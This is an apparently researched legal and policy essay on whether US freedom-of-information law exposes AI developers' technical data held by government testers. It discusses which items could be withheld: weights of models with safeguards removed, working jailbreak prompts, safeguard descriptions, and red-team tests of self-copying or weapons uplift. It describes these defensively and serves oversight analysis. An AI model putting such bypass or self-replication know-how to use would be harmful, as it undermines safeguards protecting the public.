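# Protecting AI developers' technical data from release under freedom-of-information law

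## What freedom-of-information law covers and what AI developers give to governments

Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to see records that governments hold. In the United States, the federal law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. It requires agencies to hand over any requested record unless one of nine exemptions covers it. Agencies hold many records from private companies, and in the past few years these have come to include technical data about artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, let government testers use models before release. They also give the government test results, incident reports and descriptions of how their safeguards work. Some of this material could help competitors or people trying to get around the safeguards. It could also help the public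 check whether the companies and the government are doing their jobs, which is the purpose of FOIA.

### Who may ask, and for what

*The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service (Sheffner, 2020), traces the law to discontent with an older statute. That statute let agencies withhold information whenever they judged secrecy to be in the public interest, and people whose requests were refused had no right to sue. FOIA gave them that right, and a federal judge can now order an agency to produce records it has wrongly withheld.

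Any person may make a request, including companies, associations and foreigners, and courts have generally treated foreign governments as persons too. Requesters need not give a reason. Their identity usually does not affect the outcome either, because the Supreme Court has held that information FOIA opens to one person belongs to all. An agency therefore cannot use FOIA to release a developer's test results only to a careful academic. An exception that matters for AI is that intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), may not release records to foreign governments or their representatives.

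FOIA applies to executive branch departments and agencies, but not to Congress or the federal courts. It also excludes White House units whose only function is to advise and assist the president, such as the National Security Council. It covers the Office of Management and Budget, which has its own authority.

Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1989, a document counts as an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. The test covers documents that outsiders wrote. Control is the harder part to judge. The federal appeals court in Washington considers whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. A developer can state in its terms that it keeps control of what it hands over, but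 those terms will probably not stop a document from counting as an agency record if government testers have built an evaluation on it.

An agency's right to obtain a document does not make the document an agency record if the agency never uses that right, and FOIA does not require an agency to create a record to answer a request. Logs that stay on a developer's servers are therefore mostly not covered by FOIA until someone in government takes a copy. However, the same appeals court has treated data held by a third party as agency records where the agency had what the court called constructive control.

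### The nine exemptions

The table summarizes each exemption and shows its share of all exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal 2025. The figures come from the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

| Exemption | What it covers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy | 0.21% |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | 0.11% |
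| 3 | Information that another federal statute shields from release | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person outside the government | 0.68% |
| 5 | Memoranda and letters within or between agencies that would be privileged in litigation, such as drafts and legal advice | 6.03% |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | 36.02% |
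| 7 | Law-enforcement records, where release would risk one of six listed harms | 49.82% |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of financial institutions | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | 0.01% |

Exemption 4 is the obvious exemption for a company's technical data, but agencies cite it far less often than the privacy and law-enforcement exemptions. This probably has more to do with which agencies receive requests than with how strong the exemption is. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests in fiscal 2025, and presumably few of those concerned trade secrets.

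As Sheffner stresses, the exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Under a foreseeable-harm rule in force since 2016, an agency may withhold only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

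Agencies usually release records with some passages blacked out. In fiscal 2025, they decided 824,767 requests on their merits. They released records in full in 18.9% of these cases, released them in part in 74.8%, and refused everything in 6.3%. Disputes over a developer's document tend to be about particular paragraphs and figures rather than the whole document.

### Deadlines and the backlog

An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Many agencies miss this deadline. According to the Department of Justice, agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, 13.7% more than the year before, and finished 1,635,055. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27% to 339,671, while the staff who handle requests shrank from the equivalent of about 5,600 full-time workers to about 4,800.

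Federal agencies took 49 days on average to answer simple requests. The Commerce Department, whose staff do much of the federal testing of AI models, averaged between 20 and 30 days. A request for AI test records would more likely go into the complex queue, which is for requests that involve large volumes of material or require the agency to consult others. About a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. Some agencies are far slower, even for simple requests. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer a simple request, and that many reporters have given up on the law for anything urgent.

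Agencies' delays give developers some accidental protection, since a model may well be on sale before an agency answers a request about its testing. Developers would be unwise to rely on this, because a requester can sue once the agency's deadline has passed, and a description of safeguards may stay sensitive for as long as the company uses them.

FOIA does not bind state or local governments. States have their own public-records laws, with their own exemptions, so the same report can fall under different rules when held by California and by the federal government.

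### What reaches the federal government

The best-established federal channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their agreements, and all five major American laboratories now take part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

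NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives a fair idea of what developers share with the government. By the time it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses to answer questions about them. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The material can therefore spread well beyond the office that received it, and someone can request it from any agency that has a copy.

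CAISI has become less open about its work. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If an evaluator publishes nothing, a FOIA request becomes one of the few ways to learn what it found. If the White House office only advises the president, FOIA may not cover papers that office alone holds, though it does cover the copies at Commerce.

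A second channel dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides with the help of a classified benchmark. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, though earlier drafts reportedly had 90. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure. The government's 30 days come before release to those partners, so it may first see a model well over a month before the public does.

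The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, security, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and leaves the details to a framework that officials were to write within 60 days. They met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would see the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project has sued for the text. The government has refused to release any part of the 30 records it found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework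 Records*.

Nobody outside the process knows exactly what confidentiality the government has promised. Whatever the terms, a promise made under an executive order does not create a new FOIA exemption, because an executive order is not a statute.

The amount of data at stake could grow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies in the review may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also says that storing these details in federal systems would attract hackers, a danger that no FOIA exemption can reduce. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although OpenAI's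 chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its Astra model.

### Voluntary and compelled sharing

Both of these federal channels are voluntary in law. Section 3 of the order expressly rules out reading it to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. CAISI has no permanent basis in statute and no power to demand documents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These are events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a loss of control over the model that causes injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects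 how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The difference between required and voluntary sharing matters for two reasons. First, courts applying Exemption 4 have at times considered whether a company had to supply the information. Second, the most common policy argument for secrecy is that companies will share less if they fear release. This argument is strongest when companies are free to refuse, but it still has some force when the law requires them to report, because they may include less detail if they expect outsiders to read the report.

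The federal review may not be voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy piece also by Conner, bases its case on events in June 2026. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved it in July. Legal commentary on Mondaq is more guarded but also suggests that participation may be close to mandatory, because companies that decline risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

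These events are good evidence of pressure, but they concern when a company may release a model and do not show that any law required a developer to hand over a particular document. It therefore seems safer to treat submissions under the order as voluntary for FOIA purposes, while giving somewhat less weight to the claim that a frightened company would simply withdraw. The federal government could also compel developers to submit information. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note in WSGR Data Advisor that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require model-makers to give the Commerce Department such information, and that the president still has authority to demand it.

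### A sample submission

To see how these distinctions apply, suppose a developer is preparing to release a powerful model. It gives CAISI items (a) to (e) below, having already sent the incident report to California. CAISI then writes item (f).

| Item | Basis for sharing | What the agency holds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Access to a model with safeguards reduced | Voluntary | Whatever prompts, outputs and notes the testers save; the weights only if the developer hands over a copy |
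| (b) Description of the safeguards | Voluntary | The developer's document |
| (c) The developer's dangerous-capability test results | Voluntary | The developer's document |
| (d) Incident report | Compelled in California, voluntary at CAISI | Copies in two places, under two public-records laws |
| (e) List of customers proposed for early access | Voluntary | The developer's document, perhaps with officials' changes |
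| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | None: CAISI wrote it | A record that the agency created |

What the government receives under item (a) is not fully settled. The executive order provides for "access" to a model, while WSGR Data Advisor interprets the 30-day window as giving the federal government a copy of the model itself. If testers query the model on the company's servers, the government is left with transcripts, but if they receive the weights, it has the company's most valuable file. Item (d) shows that "voluntary" and "compelled" describe each act of handing over a text, since the same text appears in both places. Item (f) is the government's own work, but it may well repeat whole passages from (b) and (c), and an official reviewing it for release would have to trace each passage to its source.

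## Sorting the data by the harm that release would do

The six items in the sample submission are not equally sensitive, and most contain some passages that could hurt someone if released and others that could not. A developer that asks an agency to keep all of it secret will therefore probably fail. It is better to ask of each passage who could use it to do harm that they cannot do already, when that harm would end, and what the public would miss while the passage is withheld.

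### Which harms justify secrecy

Developers have four main reasons to fear the release of their technical data. Competitors could copy their work, attackers could use the data to steal a model or get around its safeguards, lawyers could use it in court, and it could embarrass the company.

The risk of copying and the risk of attack can each justify secrecy. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a submission to the White House consultation on its AI Action Plan, asked the US government to oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products, or give adversaries "a roadmap" for jailbreaking models (getting them to ignore their safeguards). In the same consultation, Anthropic (2025) concentrated on theft. It argued that by stealing a model, a foreign rival would gain the product of computing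 power that export controls are supposed to deny it.

The risk of attack is a stronger reason to withhold data than the risk of commercial harm. A developer loses money when a competitor copies its product, and companies may invest less in research if this happens often. But an attacker who learns how to get a model's help with a weapon could harm people who had no say in what the developer recorded or with whom it shared the information.

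The risk of a lawsuit is a poor reason for secrecy. If an incident report helps an injured person prove that a company was careless, the company has to pay for harm it caused, as the law intends. Google raised a more serious worry, complaining that wrongly granted patents let foreign entities bring suits that subject "highly sensitive technical information to discovery", the stage at which each side must give the other its documents. The harm there is that a rival sees the technology, which already counts as copying.

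Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold data either, because FOIA exists partly to expose failures. A company may fairly worry that people will misread a raw test score, but it can publish an explanation. Companies rarely admit that they want to avoid embarrassment and are more likely to call the document a security risk. One check is whether the company publishes the same kind of information when the results are good. If it advertises the tests that its model passed, it will struggle to argue that releasing a failed test of the same kind would help attackers.

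### What developers have asked for

Trade associations made the most explicit requests for a FOIA exemption, in October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had proposed that companies developing the most capable models report to it every quarter. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the government wanted to know how companies protected their model weights and what their red-team tests had found, including whether a model could copy itself, find software vulnerabilities or help people make biological weapons. BIS had already collected a first round of answers through a compulsory survey in January 2024.

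BIS promised to treat all of this as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but the associations wanted the promise to mention FOIA. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) urged BIS to "explicitly state" in the rule that the reports would be exempt from FOIA requests. It argued that this would protect proprietary information with possible security implications and build trust between BIS and companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for an exemption, arguing that the reports would contain highly sensitive information.

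The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) was more cautious. It asked BIS to clarify whether it would exempt the data, and seemed at least as worried about hackers as about FOIA. It pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and criticised the plan to collect reports by email. None of the three associations gave an example of a competitor or attacker using FOIA, or said which parts of a report most needed protection. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposal in January 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

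Individual developers asked for less when they wrote to the White House two months later. OpenAI (2025) proposed "strong protections for any company information shared" in voluntary partnerships with the government, a request for general confidentiality rather than a FOIA exemption. It listed these protections among the incentives for companies to take part, along with an easier route to government contracts. Google did not mention FOIA. It objected to rules requiring companies to disclose information, such as those under discussion in the European Union, but its reasons would apply equally to a document that an agency released.

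Anthropic wanted government testers to have classified computing facilities and AI companies to have classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies. Its proposals on government testing did not include a FOIA exemption. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, then had Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Its *FMF Response* (2025) backed voluntary testing and information-sharing without asking for any confidentiality in return.

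OpenAI returned to the subject in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal AI law. It praised California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models for Congress, which would then override the state laws. Under the proposal, developers would publish reports on how they handle severe risks, with redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. This proposal too covered what companies publish themselves, not records that a government holds.

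In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything and that each developer would choose its own redactions. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy in confidence with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. This would be a good check on the companies, but it would also put the most sensitive version of every report into government files, where people could request it under FOIA.

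In these documents, the explicit calls for a FOIA exemption come from associations with broad memberships, not from the few companies that train frontier models. One likely reason is that the 2024 proposal would have made reporting compulsory, while the developers were mostly describing partnerships they could leave. The developers may also have expected to settle confidentiality privately in their agreements with the government. Their silence does not show that they are unconcerned, but these submissions are not evidence that they have demanded an exemption.

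### Whether competitors use FOIA

Research on who files requests partly supports the fear that competitors will use them to get developers' data. In *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), law professor Margaret Kwoka draws on a study of agencies' request logs from 2013. She found that businesses use FOIA to get information about competitors, research companies for clients, and prepare lawsuits. The table shows the commercial share of requests at eight agencies, using figures from slides in Kwoka's *Testimony on Fees* (2022).

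| Agency | Share of requests from commercial requesters |
|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency | 95.6% |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | 84.9% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 79.4% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 74.9% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 74.9% |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | 70.0% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 68.6% |
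| Wage and Hour Division, Labor Department | 56.9% |

These agencies are not typical. Wagner and Cuillier (2024), in *Tale of two requesters*, cite research that commercial interests are the main users of FOIA and increase delays for everyone else. That fits the large regulators, but Kwoka estimates that about 54% of requests across the whole government come from people seeking records for their own immigration cases. Journalists are a small group almost everywhere. They made 7.6% of the 229,000 requests in an analysis reported by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, though in Kwoka's figures their share reached 30% at the office of the Secretary of Defense.

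Many commercial requesters are not competitors of the company whose records they want. About 80% of requests to the EPA were for environmental records on a particular property, mostly from consultants checking sites before a sale. At the Defense Logistics Agency, most requesters wanted summaries of bids for government contracts. Some businesses resell the records they obtain. One charges $1,800 a year for access to a database of that agency's documents, according to a review of Kwoka's work posted on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research.

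Some requests serve investors. Due diligence firms, which look for risks in a company before a business deal, ask the SEC for thousands of investigative files a year. *Inside FOIA, Inc.* reports that the SEC's chief FOIA officer said these firms can learn as much from being told that no records exist as from the records themselves. Similarly, an investor or competitor who asked CAISI about tests of an unannounced AI model might learn from the answer whether the model exists.

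Filing a request also costs little. The FDA spent about $33.6 million on FOIA in fiscal 2013 and recovered $328,438 from commercial requesters, about 1% of the cost. It charged nothing for more than 40% of their requests.

None of these counts covers NIST, where CAISI sits, and the share of commercial requests is a poor measure of the danger. Only a few companies could make full use of a frontier developer's methods, and one successful request from any of them, perhaps through a law firm, would be enough to do the harm. An attacker would be even harder to identify from a request log, because requesters do not have to give a reason. The research makes it reasonable to expect that businesses would request AI records they thought useful, but it is not evidence that anyone has obtained a frontier developer's secrets this way. Some requesters plainly have other aims. The lawsuit over the unpublished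 framework for the federal review, for example, came from a nonprofit that wants to know how the government oversees AI.

### How long each kind of data stays sensitive

Data should stay secret only as long as releasing it would do harm. The SEC lets companies keep some exhibits to their public filings confidential, typically for ten years. SEC officials told Kwoka that some requesters file requests as soon as this protection expires, so business information can still be worth having after a decade.

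For most AI data, however, ten years would be far too long. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year, and that computers now take only one to two years to beat humans on a new benchmark. If that is roughly right, a competitor would learn little from two-year-old test scores, although a good training method could stay valuable for longer. The harm often ends with an event, such as a product launch or a security fix, and in those cases no fixed number of years will fit well.

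The weights of a model with its safeguards removed need the strongest protection. Anyone who had them could run the model without restrictions, and the developer could not take them back. They stay sensitive until models of similar ability are freely available. The public would learn almost nothing from reading them.

Records of the testers' conversations with the model vary more in the harm their release would do. An answer that gives working instructions for making a pathogen will be dangerous long after the model is retired, so an agency should never release it. A prompt that defeats the safeguards is dangerous until the developer blocks it. But the public has good reason to want to know which dangers the testers looked for and how hard they tried, and an agency can show this by releasing a list of topics and methods without the dangerous text.

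A description of safeguards usually mixes general claims with technical detail. Users and lawmakers benefit from knowing that a company screens requests about biological weapons, and a competitor or attacker gains little from knowing it. An attacker gains much more from the exact rules of the screening system or a list of its known gaps. These details stay sensitive for as long as the company uses the design, which may be through several models. Secrecy also weakens security in one way, because outside researchers cannot point out weaknesses in a design they never see.

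The same distinction applies to information about how a company guards its model weights, which BIS sought in 2024. A thief could use details of access controls and building security, which may change more slowly than the models do. It is much safer to reveal whether the company meets a recognised security standard, which is probably what most people want to know.

The harm from releasing test results depends largely on whether the model is on sale. Before launch, competitors can learn from the scores how far ahead a developer is and what it is about to offer. After launch, competitors can measure much of this themselves. Developers also publish some of their most worrying results. Anthropic told the White House in a public submission that its own tests had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, to support aspects of biological weapons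 development. It therefore presumably did not think the finding was too dangerous to reveal.

An agency has reason to withhold test questions until it stops using the test. Some questions contain hazardous information, and even harmless ones lose their value if developers can train on them, since a model may then score well by remembering the answers. The agency can still describe what the test measures, how many attempts the model had and whether testers removed the safeguards. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well because it is safe or because the test was easy.

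Incident reports usually need protection for the shortest time. If someone has stolen a model through a flaw in a company's systems, publishing the flaw could help others do the same, but only until the company fixes it. An investigation may justify a longer delay for particular facts, such as the name of a suspect. After that, secrecy mostly protects the company from lawsuits and embarrassment. These reports are also among the most useful to the public, since they describe failures that other developers may repeat and let people judge whether the company acted quickly.

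A list of customers who will get a model early has some commercial value, because a competitor could approach them with a rival offer. The list could also help a thief choose which customer to attack. Most of this danger passes when the model goes on general sale. The public interest in releasing the list remains, because early access to a powerful cyber model gives a company an advantage, and people may want to know whether the government helped its friends to get it.

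The evaluator's own report can contain any of these kinds of information, but its conclusions belong to the government and let the public judge both the officials and the company. If testers found a serious danger and nobody acted, embarrassment to the developer or the agency is no reason to hide it.

### The sample submission, sorted

The table applies this to the six items. It sorts them only by harm, not by whether the law already allows an agency to withhold them.

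| Item | Harm that could justify secrecy | When that harm ends | What the public would learn | How to sort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Access to a model with safeguards reduced | Theft or misuse of the weights; dangerous answers in saved transcripts | Weights: when similar models are freely available. Dangerous answers: never | Which dangers testers looked for, and how hard they tried | Withhold weights, dangerous answers and prompts that still work; release topics and methods |
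| (b) Description of the safeguards | Help to attackers; some copying | When the company stops using the design | What protection exists and how well it works | Withhold technical details and unfixed gaps; release a general account |
| (c) The developer's dangerous-capability test results | Hazardous or reusable test questions; clues to an unreleased product | Scores: at launch. Reusable questions: when the test retires. Hazardous content: never | How dangerous the model is and how carefully the developer checked | Release scores and methods after launch; withhold sensitive questions and outputs |
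| (d) Incident report | Help to attackers through an unfixed flaw | When the company fixes the flaw | What went wrong and how the company responded | Release after the fix, even if it invites lawsuits |
| (e) List of customers proposed for early access | Rival offers; help to thieves choosing a target | Mostly when the model goes on general sale | Who gets an advantage, and whether the choice was fair | Withhold until general sale, then release |
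| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | Whatever sensitive details it repeats from (a) to (c) | When those details stop being sensitive | What the government found and whether it tested well | Release the conclusions; remove only the sensitive details |

Item (b) is hard to sort when the safeguards do not work, because an attacker and a worried citizen would want the same fact. If the developer can fix the problem soon, a short delay protects people and does the public little harm. If it cannot, a long delay is harder to defend, because attackers may find the weakness on their own while everyone else keeps trusting the model. The agency could then disclose that the safeguard is unreliable and what kind of misuse it fails to stop, but withhold the prompts that defeat it.

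## Testing the data against the exemptions that already exist

An agency can withhold a passage only if it fits the wording of an exemption, however harmful its release would be. For a developer's documents, the first exemption to consider is Exemption 4, which has separate tests for trade secrets and for confidential commercial or financial information. Agencies often claim several exemptions for the same passage, so a passage that fails both tests may still be exempt as classified information, internal deliberation or a law-enforcement record.

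### Trade secrets

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in ordinary business use. The Justice Department's guide to the exemption traces the definition to *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, a 1983 ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. A trade secret is a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its products and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to how the company makes the product. Courts have therefore protected blueprints and drug formulas, but not a description of an airbag's features and performance.

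On that definition, model weights and training methods should qualify. Test results are a harder case, because they describe how a finished product behaves. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) reproduces a ruling of 24 August 2026 that may help developers. Tyson Foods had asked the Agriculture Department to approve a climate-friendly label for a brand of beef, and an environmental group requested the supporting papers. Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that Tyson's table of emission sources and its method of counting emissions were trade secrets. He found that they were part of the production process because Tyson could not sell the beef under that label without them, and he rejected the group's argument that they merely assessed the beef's effect on the climate.

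Similarly, a developer could argue that it uses dangerous-capability tests to decide how to train a model and which safeguards to add. This would be fairly convincing for tests whose results it uses in further training, but much less so for a final check before launch, which resembles the reports of bad reactions to implanted eye lenses that were not trade secrets under the 1983 ruling. Mehta's ruling also does not bind other judges.

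### What counts as commercial

Information that is not a trade secret must be commercial or financial to qualify for the exemption. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that the information must be commercial in itself, so a company cannot qualify just by showing that release would hurt its business. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025), the Ninth Circuit accepted two kinds of commercial information: information produced for sale, and information that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

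That case concerned reports in which federal contractors listed their workers by job category, race and sex. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports after 4,141 contractors objected. One security firm argued that because it sells hours of guards' time, the number of guards it employs indicates how much it can supply. The court ordered release anyway, because the headcounts alone did not reveal what the firms sold or earned. Much of the data was six to ten years old by February 2026, when the department was due to begin releasing the reports, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026).

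Most of what AI developers submit should still count as commercial. Johnstone's examples of commercial information, taken from earlier cases, include customers' names, records of a product's health and safety, and forecasts of future business. The case for this is weaker for passages about the company rather than its product. A count of safety staff closely resembles the contractors' headcounts. A description of the locks and access controls around model weights does not obviously describe a sale either, though a court might accept that it relates to how the company earns its income.

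### What counts as confidential

Courts have changed the meaning of "confidential" more than once. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future, or to cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. Other appeals courts adopted this test, and the Eighth Circuit was still using it in *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute*, which the Supreme Court later reversed.

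The D.C. Circuit narrowed its *National Parks* test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a dispute over safety reports that a nuclear industry body had shared with its regulator. The court kept the test for information that companies had to supply. Information they supplied voluntarily was confidential if it was "of a kind that would customarily not be released to the public" by the supplier. This standard was much easier to satisfy because it depended on the supplier's usual practice rather than a prediction about competitors.

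A South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department for food-stamp sales at individual stores, and the department refused. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court used the dispute to reject the competitive-harm test, which lower courts had followed for 45 years, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Expands Application of Exemption for Business Data Under FOIA* (2019) noted. Information is now confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner gave it to the government "under an assurance of privacy".

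A company must always show that it keeps the information private. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the company also needs an assurance of confidentiality from the government, and lower courts have not fully settled the point. Writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, Larsen (2026) left it open because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had signed confidentiality agreements with everyone concerned. Trial judges in Washington have generally required no assurance for voluntary submissions, reasoning that *Critical Mass* still binds them. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required* describes an early example, the *Washington Post*'s case against the Small Business Administration. Mehta took the same view in the Tyson case. This reasoning does not settle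 whether a company needs an assurance when it had to supply the information.

An assurance of secrecy can also be implied. Cause of Action Institute's *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 Decision Highlights Problems with SCOTUS's Holding* discusses a ruling that borrowed from the law on police informants, where the circumstances in which someone speaks to the government can imply a promise of secrecy. Following Justice Department guidance of October 2019, Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues New Guidance On Exemption 4* (2019) advised companies to describe how they protect the information and any express or implied promise they received.

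A developer can avoid the open question by sharing data under a written promise of confidentiality. CAISI's agreements and the framework for the federal review presumably contain such promises, though outsiders cannot check the framework. A developer is more exposed when its staff answer an official's questions by phone or email, outside any agreement.

Even with the promise, evidence about the company's own practice is still needed. A ruling of 25 March 2026 in a case between the *Washington Post* and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is probably the closest parallel to a dispute over AI incident reports. The newspaper wanted data on crashes involving cars with driver-assistance systems. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's software versions and accounts of the crashes, but found that it had not justified withholding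 other manufacturers' information. Tesla had submitted its own evidence of how it protected the data. For the other companies, NHTSA relied on their requests for confidential treatment and its own decisions to grant them, which were not enough.

The judge also held that each company's own practice matters, not the industry's. A developer that keeps its test results private therefore does not lose protection because a rival publishes similar ones. But a developer that regularly publishes its results will find it harder to claim that it customarily keeps such results private. Anthropic's public statements about its models' biological capabilities could count against it.

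A company does not lose protection by sharing information with a few partners who agree to keep it private. Tyson, for example, had let outside consultants see its documents under nondisclosure agreements. Leaks do not necessarily end protection either. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarizes another Tesla case, in which a requester pointed to news stories and leaks about similar information. The judge required him to identify the same information in an official public disclosure, and he could not. By the same reasoning, a leaked description of a developer's safeguards would probably not oblige an agency to release the original.

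### The harm an agency must foresee

The foreseeable-harm rule has restored some of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* removed. An agency that has shown information is confidential must normally also show what harm releasing it would cause. In the D.C. Circuit's version, which Katsas (2024) sets out in *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, the agency must explain why releasing this type of record "would" do harm, not merely why it could. The agency may address similar records as a group, but general statements about the value of secrecy are not enough.

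Courts disagree about what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4. The government has argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, every release of confidential information would be harmful, and the foreseeable-harm rule would add nothing. A federal trial court in California accepted this argument in 2019, in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*. The Second Circuit in New York rejected it in *Seife v. FDA*. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* explains that the agency must foresee commercial or financial harm to the submitter, though the harm need not be substantial.

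In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court suggested that FOIA also protects the government's interest in getting companies to cooperate, which gave agencies another argument. Larsen quotes this passage but tests each withholding by asking whether release would hurt the submitter's business. The judge in the NHTSA case combined the two ideas, requiring genuine harm to the submitter's business that would discourage others from sharing. Mehta found that competitors could copy Tyson's programme without paying for the research, and he did not need to decide whether companies would share less. An agency that argues only that developers might stop cooperating would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

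Judges have recently upheld withholdings supported by detailed evidence. In *Greenspan*, NHTSA sorted Tesla's technical documents into dozens of categories and linked each to a particular harm. The judge upheld all the withholdings and observed that a release can be more harmful if a competitor can combine it with similar public data. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that in the *Washington Post* case, NHTSA failed to prove that releasing the conditions in which Tesla designed its system to operate would cause harm. The judge left that part of the case unresolved.

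The Sixth Circuit's TVA ruling shows how closely a court may examine exemption claims. A watchdog group wanted documents about industry groups that a law firm coordinated, and the court let TVA withhold the firm's legal updates and client lists. It rejected TVA's Exemption 4 claims for emails about scheduling meetings and choosing a group's name, because TVA could not explain how they would help a competitor. TVA also could not use Exemption 4 to withhold the name of the insurance employee who had negotiated its policy, because such a name is not commercial. A developer that marks every page of its submission as confidential risks having claims rejected for the same reasons.

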